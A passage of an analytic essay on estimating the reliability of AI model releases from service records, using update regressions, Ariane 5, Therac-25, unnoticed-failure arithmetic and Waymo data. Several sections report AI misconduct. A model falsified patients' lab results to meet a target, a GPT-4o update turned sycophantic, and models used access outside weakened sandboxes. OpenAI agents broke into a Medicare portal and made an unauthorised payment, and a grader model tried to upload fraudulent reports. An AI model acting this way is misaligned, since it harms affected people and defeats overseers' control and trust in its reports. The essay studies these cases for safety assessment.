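Many of the changes were very large. Among the Qwen questions that changed, the typical shift was nine answers in ten, so the new model nearly always got wrong a question that the old model nearly always got right, or the reverse. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law. Cacioli also compared his Llama results with a single run of each question. The single run missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it showed were noise.

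Cacioli also shuffled the labels showing which version had given which answers, and Qwen's real update produced no more deteriorations than the shuffled data. Swapping the labels on a question turns a large loss into an equally large gain, so the comparison can show only that losses did not outnumber gains, not that the changes were small.

Both papers tested models with seven to nine billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, on questions that the models often got wrong. A monitoring task that a model gets right 99.99% of the time has fewer borderline cases, so an update may well break a much smaller share of cases. These percentages show that regressions are a normal part of an update, but they don't estimate how often a dependable system would regress.

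### Whether newer versions are safer

Larger commercial models also regress, and on tasks closer to safety than exam questions. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) gave 119 short programming tasks to 32 models from seven families. Each task involved an operation that a careless programmer could make insecure, but the instructions did not mention security. The researchers ran 100 programs per model and task, 380,800 in all, and attacked each one to see whether it was secure.

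In every family, the newest models wrote more programs that both worked and were secure than the models two releases earlier. But some releases regressed. GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini, the earlier small model from OpenAI, on most of the 16 most troublesome types of weakness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped writing programs that run a user's text as code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro started writing them again.

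One regression seems to have come from newer models writing more sophisticated code. For a task that involved searching a text, earlier models wrote a plain search. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that let the user supply a pattern with wildcards and repetitions. This is more flexible, but an attacker can choose a pattern that keeps the computer busy indefinitely. An engineer who knew only that the new models were better programmers would not have predicted this regression.

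*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models break rules to reach a target. In one of its 40 scenarios, a model has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model overwrote the laboratory results of 25 ineligible patients so that they would qualify. Each scenario came in two wordings, which gave up to 80 runs per model, and a panel of other models judged the runs.

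Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors. The share of runs with a deliberate violation rose in four families and fell in five. Only two of these changes were clearly larger than chance, and both were increases, from 40% to 63% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 and from 6% to 21% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. In three of the families where the rate fell, the violations also became clearly less severe.

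Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations, but with only 40 scenarios, that result is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 8.8% on scenarios of this kind. Li and colleagues state that their benchmark cannot estimate how often such incidents occur in real use, because they designed every scenario to tempt the model.

The direction of change also depends on the test. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), newer Claude and GPT models consistently committed fewer violations than older ones, while the trend for Gemini and Qwen was less steady. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result for attempts to draw out harmful answers. Success rates rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models and fell by 5% for Qwen models, although Claude remained the least harmful family. For GPT, the rate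 fell by 4% for text-only requests but rose by 18% for requests that included images, so the same update made the model safer for companies that send only text and less safe for those that send images.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A regression can also reach the public after passing a developer's tests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

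OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several adjustments combined in the update, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user, and a training reward for the kind of answers to which users gave a thumbs-up. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they seem to have weakened the main training signal, which had been holding flattery in check. An impact analysis that examined each change by itself would have missed this.

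The update went through four kinds of check before release:

- Automated tests of mathematics, programming and conversation gave generally good results.
- Safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off.
- A small number of ordinary users tried it, and they seemed to like it.

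OpenAI gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. It committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, adding tests for sycophancy and giving more weight to expert testers' impressions. It also concluded that no launch is "small". It had not announced this update because it expected it to be subtle.

GPT-4o had by then been in service for almost a year and had received five major updates under the same name. Its earlier use could not have revealed the fault, which did not exist until the last round of training. OpenAI noticed the problem within days, but it affected a large share of conversations in a service that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had 500 million users a week. Two days of use would be much less likely to reveal a regression that affected one conversation in a million and left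 no obvious sign.

### Narrow training with wide effects

The sycophancy came from training that was meant to affect the model's general manner. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change unrelated behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several thousand coding answers that contained security holes without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about a fifth of the fine-tuned model's answers were malicious. Some recommended dangerous actions, and others said that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers.

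The effect depended on what the examples implied as well as on the code. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, the model did not become malicious. The researchers also trained a version that behaved badly only when a particular phrase appeared in the request, so regression tests without that phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

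Later in 2025, other groups produced similar results by training models on bad medical and financial advice, including much smaller models. OpenAI researchers found that a little more training on good examples could largely reverse the effect.

All these experiments used deliberately harmful examples, so they do not show how often ordinary fine-tuning has such effects. The malicious answers were also common enough to find with a short list of questions. But the experiments do show that a developer cannot justify keeping a service record by arguing that the new training data had nothing to do with the safety function. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, more in some categories than in others, according to research cited by Santos de Moura and colleagues.

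### A large change for the better

Behaviour can improve just as sharply. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports tests of Anthropic's models in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer in which a program can run without affecting anything outside. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and recorded whether the models would use credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of the scenarios and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions a version 5.1 in between, so the improvement may have taken two steps.

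If both models faced the same scenarios, Mythos 5.2 can have regressed in at most 3.1% of them, because that was its total failure rate. Even if all those failures were new, it still succeeded in at least 95% of the cases that Mythos 5 had handled correctly. An assessor who expected the new version to be no worse would have been right on this test.

The old record would still have overstated Mythos 5.2's failure rate by a factor of twelve. Resetting the record would have avoided counting its predecessor's behaviour against it. A rule that carried over only favourable records would be hard to justify, since GPT-5.5 committed over three times as many violations as GPT-5.1 in the tests by Li and colleagues.

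The improvement may also be smaller in real use. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model that stays inside the sandbox because it suspects a test might not stay there when it doesn't suspect one.

### Failures that successive versions share

The best argument against a complete reset is that successive versions tend to fail on the same cases. In one comparison, Yan and colleagues trained the same small network twice, and each copy was wrong on about 30% of the images. If the copies had made their mistakes independently, the second would have regressed on 21% of the images, but it regressed on 6.4%. Nearly 80% of the second copy's mistakes were on images the first had also got wrong, compared with the 30% or so expected by chance.

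The overlap is weaker in the language model data. By Sheng and Lu's figures, about 78% of the difficult questions that Qwen 3 got wrong were ones Qwen 2.5 had also got wrong. But Qwen 2.5 was wrong on 59% of all the questions, so much of this overlap would have occurred by chance.

Some failures are common to models from different developers. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that nearly all the models, in all seven families, wrote users' text into log files without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge entries. Removing them takes only one extra step, but no family's newest release included it. A company that knew of this weakness in its old model would have been right to expect it in the new one.

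Attacks designed for one version carry over to others much less. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes an automated search for prompts that draw harmful content from four generations of Google's Gemma models. The search succeeded in 19% of attempts on Gemma 2, 34% on Gemma 3 and 12% on Gemma 4. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks that worked on one generation also worked on another. A likely reason for the difference is that a hard question is hard for every version, while an attack tuned to one version exploits its peculiarities.

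Shared failures make the old record useful as a list of things to check. They help much less in showing that the new version is dependable, because that requires it to succeed where the old version did. Suppose four-fifths of the new version's failures are old ones. If the old version failed once in 100,000 demands, the new version repeats old failures at most that often, so its total failure probability is at most 1 in 80,000. But the assessor can learn that the share is four-fifths only by examining many of the new version's failures, and by then the new version has a record of its own.

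### Regressions too rare for these tests

The largest group of formerly correct answers in Sheng and Lu's data contained 3,437 answers, all from one set of mathematics problems. If none had regressed, the usual calculation would have supported a regression rate of no more than about 1 in 1,100 at 95% confidence. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, a developer would need 300,000 formerly correct cases from the model's actual use, with no regressions.

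Some failures are rare even in conditions that make them more likely. After its models had affected outside parties during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of runs in which a model might have had internet access, and at first found three incidents. These runs involved more than one version, but suppose a single version caused incidents at that rate, about one in 47,000 runs. As with a compressed model, a test of a few thousand runs would probably show no incidents for this version or for a successor with twice the incident rate. With a million runs of each, an assessor would expect about 21 incidents from the old version and 43 from the new one, which is enough to tell them apart.

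## Whether past use resembles future use, and whether failures were noticed

A developer can avoid regressions by leaving a version alone, but even an unchanged version can become less reliable if people start using it differently. Its record can also overstate its reliability, because it leaves out failures that nobody noticed.

### What a change of use can cost

Suppose a landlord uses a language model to pick out tenants' messages that report a gas leak. The model catches every report in English but misses 1 in 100 in Portuguese. In a city where 2% of the reports are in Portuguese, it misses 1 report in 5,000. In a city where 20% are in Portuguese, it misses 1 in 500. The same model fails ten times as often because its operational profile, or mix of inputs, is different.

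The formula for the probability of failure on demand also limits how bad such a change can be. If no input becomes more than k times as common, then

new failure probability = Σ P_new(x) · F(x) ≤ k · Σ P_old(x) · F(x)

so the failure probability rises at most k-fold. An assessor can apply this to kinds of input, such as languages, if the mix within each kind stays the same. In the example k is 10, and the failure probability rises by the full factor because all the failures are in the group that grew. If the model had missed the same share of messages in both languages, the move would have made no difference. An assessor who does not know which inputs cause failures has to assume the worst, so a record that supported 1 in 5,000 in the first city supports only 1 in 500 in the second.

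No value of k covers a kind of input that never occurred in the old use. If such inputs make up a share q of the new use, the failure probability could be as high as k times the old probability, plus q. In a third city, where 1 leak report in 1,000 is in a language the model has never handled, the old record alone cannot support a claim that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000.

### A rocket with a different flight path

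On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 exploded on its first flight. Its engineers had reused Ariane 4's inertial reference system, which tells the autopilot where the rocket is and how it is moving. According to Schäbe and Braband, the engineers did less testing because they relied on a qualitative proven-in-use argument.

The reused software converted several measurements from one number format to another. To keep the computer's workload below 80%, the Ariane 4 programmers had protected only four of seven variables against values too large to convert. They left the other three unprotected because they thought physical limits or a wide margin would keep the values small enough. One of the three depended on horizontal velocity. The programmers were right about Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and the value became too large to convert.

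The backup unit ran the same software on much the same data, so it failed too. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, describes normal behaviour for 36 seconds and then the simultaneous failure of both units. The autopilot treated their diagnostic messages as flight data. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) records that the rocket veered off its path at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, broke up and exploded.

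The board, as quoted by ESA, blamed errors in the software's specification and design. Those errors had been present on every Ariane 4 flight but caused no failure, because the inputs that triggered them never occurred. In the formula, F was already 1 for those inputs, and the new flight path raised P above zero.

Schäbe and Braband credit the component with 116 flawless Ariane 4 missions, but their count runs to 2003 and so includes flights made after the accident. Even 116 flawless flights would support only a claim that the failure probability was below about 1 in 39 per flight, at 95% confidence, which is far short of any serious safety claim. The main problem was that Ariane 4 never reached the velocities involved in the accident, so even a thousand times as many flights would have provided no more evidence about them.

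### Similar use or identical use

Ladkin considers the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 too loose because it asks only for "sufficiently similar" use. In his temperature-sensor story, the assessor accepted the new plant as similar because its conditions were still within the sensor's specification. A specification lists the conditions a product must withstand, but not how often each has occurred in its past use. Ladkin would instead require an identical distribution of inputs, and IEC adopted similarly strict wording in its 2016 specification.

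Schäbe and Braband argue for a looser requirement. They say earlier writers reached very restrictive conditions because they started from elementary probability models. The assumptions of the more general theorem behind a constant failure rate need to hold only approximately, so it is enough that the component has run in similar environments that are typical for that kind of component and vary as they normally would. They want standards committees to set minimum requirements and assessors to make sure suppliers meet them.

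Future use is almost never identical to past use. Even in the same plant, next year's weather, operators and raw materials will differ from this year's. Taken literally, the strict rule would prevent a supplier from using a product's record to support keeping it where it is already installed. Ladkin himself relaxes the rule later in his essay, where he infers from a new customer's similar environment that the distribution of inputs is identical.

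A supplier can use the factor k instead of arguing over the two words. The supplier lists the kinds of input, states how much more common each might become, and weakens the claim by the largest factor. Ariane 5's engineers would have had to compare its horizontal velocities with Ariane 4's, and would have found values with no precedent. The sensor's supplier would have had to count how often harsh conditions occurred and how long the software ran through them without a restart. The method still needs a complete list of the kinds of input that matter, which is realistic for a pressure trip but much less so for a general-purpose language model.

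### Why the use of a language model keeps changing

People can type anything into a chatbot. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes how OpenAI searches ChatGPT conversations for misbehaviour that its tests did not anticipate, and says that some problems appear only in the full range of real use. In the examples, one user asked for the epicentre of an earthquake they had just felt, and another asked for a spreadsheet macro without making clear whether it should delete certain cells or whole rows. The model chose whole rows, and the user lost data. Someone listing kinds of input in advance might include "requests for macros" but would probably not list ambiguous requests to delete data separately.

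Some users are also looking for inputs that make the model fail. Engineers can treat the demands on a reactor's protection system as random because the reactor's pressure patterns aren't chosen to defeat it. A prompt that defeats a language model's safeguards might occur by chance once in 10 million requests, but if somebody posts it online and other users copy it until it makes up 1 in 10,000 requests, k is 1,000. Users can also get past safeguards by persisting, even without a clever prompt. In one of Sheahan's cases, the model first advised a user against asking another person for money, then wrote a polished request for a gift card.

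A better model can also attract harder work. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on routine tasks | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Failures on hard tasks | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Share of tasks that are hard | 1% | 10% |
| Failures overall | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,800 |

The new version fails half as often as the old one on both easy and hard tasks, but almost three times as often overall, because users trust it with more of the hard ones. If the developer tested both versions on a sample of last year's requests, the new one would fail half as often. That result would be correct for those requests, but it would not predict the failure rate in service, where a larger share of the tasks are hard.

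The size of this effect for a real model depends on its users. A model that sorts leak reports gets the same kind of work however capable it is, while users of a general assistant can give it new kinds of task as soon as a better version appears. Developers are well placed to measure this change. OpenAI, for example, already uses models to review millions of conversations for problems, and could use the same approach to count the tasks of each kind before and after a release.

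An agent, a model that carries out a task by using tools and websites, also partly determines its own inputs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it broke into a different agency's statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A less persistent version with the same task might have stopped at the first refusal and never encountered the portal. Giving two versions the same tasks therefore doesn't ensure that they receive the same inputs.

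### Overdoses that nobody recognised

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that overdosed six patients, had problems both because its software was used differently than before and because of how failures were noticed. Its maker, AECL, based the software partly on that of earlier machines. According to Hackaday (2015), the computer was originally a convenience that made setup faster. For the Therac-25, AECL removed many of the manual controls and the hardware interlocks, which had prevented dangerous settings whatever the computer did, so the software had to detect danger by itself.

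*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the earlier Therac-20 had the same fault that fast typing triggered on the Therac-25. There it was only a nuisance, because independent protective circuits kept it from harming patients. The Therac-20's good record therefore reflected the software and the hardware protection together. Leveson's 30-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, adds that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

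A company could make the same mistake with a language model. Suppose a clerk checks every answer before it goes to a customer, and after a year without complaints the company removes the clerk. That year's record shows how the model and the clerk performed together. To judge the model alone, the company needs to know how many dangerous answers the clerk stopped, and it can know that only if the clerk wrote them down.

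The Therac-25 went into service in 1983, and the first known overdose happened on 3 June 1985 at the Kennestone hospital in Georgia. Leveson and Turner say that nobody acknowledged a malfunction there until people understood the later accidents. The same happened at Yakima, in Washington state, where a patient developed parallel stripes of reddened skin on her hip in December 1985 and the staff continued her treatment on the same machine. AECL had modified that machine three months earlier, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. At the end of 1985, only one of the three overdoses had been acknowledged.

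People also looked for the wrong kind of fault. *The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that the first safety analysis left out the software, and that when problems began, investigators assumed a hardware cause and examined only the hardware. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed the software.

The machine had also seen little service before the first accident. Nobody published the total use, so Schäbe and Braband's figure of 50,000 treatments is an estimate. They assume that the 11 machines had a total of 20 machine-years of use by 1987, with 250 working days a year and 20 patients a day, and they place half of the resulting 100,000 treatments before the first overdose. They compare the 50,000 treatments with the 300,000 failure-free hours needed for SIL 1, as if each treatment had lasted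 an hour. This overstates the machine's use, because ten machine-years of eight-hour days come to only about 20,000 hours, one-fifteenth of the requirement. They also assume that a working complaints system recorded every failure, but the events at Kennestone and Yakima show that it did not.

### Wrong answers that look right

Radiation overdoses left burns at Kennestone and Yakima that took people months to understand, but a wrong answer from a language model may leave no sign. People often ask a question because they do not know the answer, so they cannot tell a plausible error from the truth. The user who asked about the earthquake could object because they had felt it, and the model still insisted several times that there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in their area. Someone asking the same question from another country would probably have believed the answer.

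The harm may also come later and affect someone else. If a model summarises an inspection report and leaves out a cracked weld, the manager who reads the summary sees nothing wrong. If the weld fails two years later, investigators will look at the weld and perhaps at the inspector, but may never ask who or what wrote the summary.

To find such failures, OpenAI uses models as judges to look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then to examine whether ChatGPT did something wrong. Sheahan reports that these conversations are about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models, and that the judges found some problems that users seemed not to have noticed. Searching these conversations is therefore more efficient, but it will still miss most violations if there are few such conversations. If they make up 10% of all conversations, and violations are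 twice as common in them as in the rest, they contain only about 18% of all violations.

A search based on users' displeasure is also a poor way to find errors that please them. Ordinary users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release liked it. A user who gets confident support for a dangerous plan may leave the conversation happier.

In OpenAI's tests, newer judges found more of the real problems and raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5 did better than the earlier OpenAI model o3, which did better than the still earlier o1. A developer who has kept old conversations, and has permission to use them, can therefore search them again with a newer judge and find failures that the first search missed. But better judges also make versions harder to compare. If a new version has twice as many recorded failures as the old one, the judge may now be finding twice as large a share of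 them.

### The arithmetic of unnoticed failures

Let d be the probability that somebody notices a given dangerous failure. If the system fails on a share p of demands, people notice a failure on a share p·d. A record of n independent demands with no reported failure therefore limits p·d instead of p. At 95% confidence, the failure-free formula becomes

p ≤ 3 / (n · d)

For 300,000 demands without a report, the result depends heavily on d:

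| Share of dangerous failures noticed | Failure probability supported |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 100,000 |
| Half | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

If people notice only one failure in ten, the record supports a claim ten times weaker. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands would fail about 30 times in this record. People would notice three of those failures on average, with a 5% chance of noticing none.

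A change of use weakens the claim further. If people notice one failure in ten and some inputs may become ten times as common, the same 300,000 demands support only a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Collecting a hundred times as many demands would make up for both factors only if the assessor has estimated them correctly.

Ladkin requires a guarantee that every failure is detected, but under the formula, a supplier who can show that people notice at least half of the failures needs only a record twice as long. Showing this is the harder task, and one way to do it is to compare two independent searches of the same conversations. Suppose users report 40 failures, expert reviewers find 50, and ten appear on both lists. The users found ten of the reviewers' 50, or 20%, which suggests that their 40 reports are a fifth of about 200 failures.

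This estimate is probably too low, because the two searches are rarely independent. Both are likely to find the obvious failures and miss the subtle ones. An average value of d can also hide a type of failure that nobody notices. For that type d is zero, so a period of service without reports, however long, puts no limit on how often it happens.

Suppose the old version had 40 reported failures and the new one had 20 over the same number of demands. If people noticed 40% of the old version's failures but only 10% of the new version's, because the new ones looked more plausible, then the true number of failures doubled from about 100 to about 200 even though reports fell by half.

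### The agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI had much better means of noticing failures in 2026 than a hospital had in 1985, because it ran its agents on its own systems and kept records of what they did. After some of the agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, the company began to publish cases of misbehaviour. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 cases by mid-October. Most dated from May and June, and OpenAI usually took months to find them or make them public. The four cases added in mid-October were all from June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September.

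In one of these cases, a model taking part in a test on 26 June made a payment with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September, although the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, had contained the question of whether it had permission. In another case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it, and the question of whether this was ethical appeared several times in its chain of thought. In both cases the evidence existed from the first day, but nobody had acted on it. Complete logs make it possible to discover a failure later, but the failure does not count in the record until someone or something finds it.

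Automated checking did not reliably catch these failures. A model graded the hospital research, and it marked some of the answers correct. In the most recent of the 19 cases, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. A developer who counts failures with such a grader needs to know how often the grader fails, and especially whether it fails on the same cases as the model it is checking.

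The Medicare breach shows how long each step in noticing and reporting a failure can take. According to Information Age, the agent broke into the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address for security tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

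OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, almost as long as the eight weeks between recent releases of Anthropic's Opus models. If every failure took that long to find, a version's record after eight weeks in service would include only failures from its first two days. At 1,000 demands a day, the developer could count 2,000 demands instead of 56,000, which would support a failure probability of 1 in 670 instead of 1 in 19,000. An assessor should therefore leave out the most recent demands, because there has not yet been time to find their failures.

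People outside OpenAI found some of the incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective found messages from a swarm of agents on an obscure German wiki, then identified more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had acted without authorisation. OpenAI said it had regarded the wiki incident as similar to misbehaviour it had already described publicly, and that there was no clear standard yet for reporting such cases, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI also conceded in its report on the Hugging Face attack that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). People can therefore see an event but leave it out of the record because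 they have not decided that it counts as a failure.

These cases do not belong in the service history of any public version, because they happened during training, testing or internal use, and the Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Dividing the 19 published cases by the billions of runs would not give a usable failure rate either, because nobody knows how many cases the reviewers missed or how many of the runs gave a model any opportunity to cause harm.

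Comparing developers by their published incidents is equally unreliable. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, of which 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, because a developer that publishes nothing would have no incidents on such a list.

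Governments have started to consider reporting rules. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet conducted into the Medicare breach, calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this does not yet create a duty to report. In the European Union, according to Fortune's (2026) coverage of the wiki incident, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The United States has no such law.

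A deadline of this kind could have shortened the four weeks or more between OpenAI's internal note about the Medicare breach and its email to the agency. It would have helped less in the weeks before the note, when the company did not yet know it had anything to report. Rules about serious incidents also do not cover ordinary wrong answers that users believe, which may be the most common dangerous failure of a language model in use.

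## What a model family's record says about its next release

The next release would start with no record of its own even if the developer had noticed every failure of its earlier models. But the same company built them all, with many of the same people and methods. If ten releases in a row have served well, the company probably knows how to build a good one, and its eleventh may deserve some trust before anyone has used it. This is the best form of the family argument, because it treats each release as a new item and bases the credit on the development process instead.

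Safety engineers sometimes argue the same way. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes assessors who note that many similar systems have run for a long time with very few failures, and conclude that the process that produced them will have produced another reliable one. Some engineers, for example in the nuclear industry, have advocated a statistical version of this argument.

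### A model with two stages

In the statistical version, a developer's process determines a distribution of failure rates, meaning how often it produces releases with low or high rates. Each release's failure rate is drawn at random from that distribution. Nobody knows the distribution, so the assessor starts with beliefs about it and updates them as the records of successive releases come in. The forecast for the next release averages over all the distributions that are still plausible.

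Suppose a release is acceptable if it fails dangerously on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and that only two kinds of process exist. With a good process, 99% of releases are acceptable, and with a poor one, 70%. The assessor initially considers the two equally likely, so the chance that a given release is unacceptable is 15.5%. Then ten releases all turn out to be acceptable. The chance of this is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, with a good process and 0.70¹⁰, or about 0.03, with a poor one. The probability that the developer has a good process therefore rises from 50% to about 97%, and the chance that the next release is unacceptable becomes

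0.97 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.30 ≈ 0.019

The family's record has cut the risk of a bad release from 15.5% to about 2%. About half of the remaining risk comes from doubt about the process, which further good releases would reduce. The other half would remain even if the assessor were certain the process was good, because a good process still produces a bad release one time in a hundred.

Littlewood and colleagues see two drawbacks in this approach. One is that the assessor must judge how likely each possible process is before looking at the record, usually with little basis. If the assessor in the example allows for a third kind of process, with 90% acceptable releases, and considers all three equally likely, the same ten good releases leave a 4% chance that the next is unacceptable. If the assessor keeps the original two processes but gives the good one only a 10% chance at the start, that chance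 is 7%. The assessor cannot tell from the record which starting point is right.

The other drawback is that the model suits only nominally identical systems in identical surroundings, such as 200 pumps of one design in similar plants. Littlewood and colleagues say that such close similarity is often hard to demonstrate, especially for software. They are more hopeful about replacing a known system with a better one that does the same job in the same place, which requires a different calculation.

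Apparently similar systems can have very different crash rates. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Waymo's and Cruise's fleets of driverless taxis in San Francisco. Waymo's cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles over about a million miles. Cruise's had 58.6 over half a million miles under one permit and 63.9 over a quarter of a million under another. An assessor who used the pooled average of about 34 to predict each fleet's crash rate would have put Waymo's at more than twice its actual value and Cruise's at little more than half. Unlike these fleets, the releases in a model family come from a single developer, but that alone does not make them alike.

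### Counting releases instead of requests

An assessor can avoid choosing starting beliefs by asking only what the record rules out. Suppose each release has the same probability θ of being unacceptable, whatever happened with the others. The chance that k releases in a row are all acceptable is then (1 − θ)ᵏ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on θ:

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

This is the same reasoning as for failure-free demands, with whole releases in place of demands. The last column below assumes a new release every eight weeks, about the pace of Anthropic's Opus models in 2026.

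| Acceptable releases in a row | Upper bound on the chance that the next is unacceptable | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 9 months |
| 10 | 26% | 18 months |
| 20 | 14% | 3 years |
| 59 | 5% | 9 years |
| 299 | 1% | 46 years |

The number of requests does not appear in the formula. A billion requests to each of ten releases might leave no doubt that all ten were acceptable, but the bound would still be 26% because there are only ten releases. More requests help the assessor judge each past release correctly, but the bound is calculated as if those judgments were already correct.

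The true risk may be far below the 26% bound. In the example with two kinds of process, it was about 2% after the same ten releases. But both calculations use the same record, so the difference comes entirely from what the assessor assumed beforehand. A developer who wants credit for the lower figure has to defend those assumptions.

One bad release also weakens the claim considerably. OpenAI judged its flattering GPT-4o update unacceptable, and one such release among the ten would raise the bound from 26% to 39%.

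Even a 5% risk of an unacceptable release is large compared with a typical safety target. Suppose an unacceptable release might fail on 1 in 100 demands. After 59 good releases, the assessor has to allow for a 5% chance that the next release is unacceptable and a 95% chance that it fails on up to 1 in 10,000 demands. The average failure probability could then be as high as 1 in 1,700, so nine years of good releases would not support a claim of 1 in 10,000 for the next one.

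### Why the bound is still too generous

These figures apply only if the next release comes from the same process as the earlier ones. Pumps from one production line nearly meet this condition, but AI developers usually release a new model because they have changed something, such as the size of the training run, the kind of feedback, or what the model can do. The family argument applies the same-item condition to the method instead of the model, but the method changes too. If a developer has used a different training method for each of ten releases, it has only one result per method, and no results for the new method used in the eleventh release.

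New abilities make this worse because they allow failures that earlier releases could not have had. If ten models could only answer questions, their records contain no evidence about whether an eleventh that can also spend money will make payments without permission. Earlier records also contain no evidence about any harder work that users give a more capable model.

Releases are also not independent of each other. Five versions fine-tuned from one base model share most of their training, which may be why all five have good records. If the next release has a new base, the assessor might reasonably count the five as little more than one result. With a single result, the upper bound is 95%, so the record rules out almost nothing. If the next release is a sixth version of the old base, the similarity helps the developer, because the new version will probably behave much like the other five.

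A new release may also be better than the past average, because developers learn from failures and add tests for them. But a family can improve overall while some releases get worse, as happened in programming tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues. The overall trend therefore cannot show whether the next release will be worse.

### Driverless taxis as the best case

Driverless taxis meet the conditions for pooling better than language models do. Their job changes little between releases, and the operator knows how far they have driven. American rules require companies to report even minor crashes, so few failures go unrecorded. Waymo, which has published the most driverless mileage, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Most of its published results pool all those miles across software and hardware releases and compare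 them with human driving in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes with any injury, while human drivers would have had more than 1,000. The reduction in injury crashes ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

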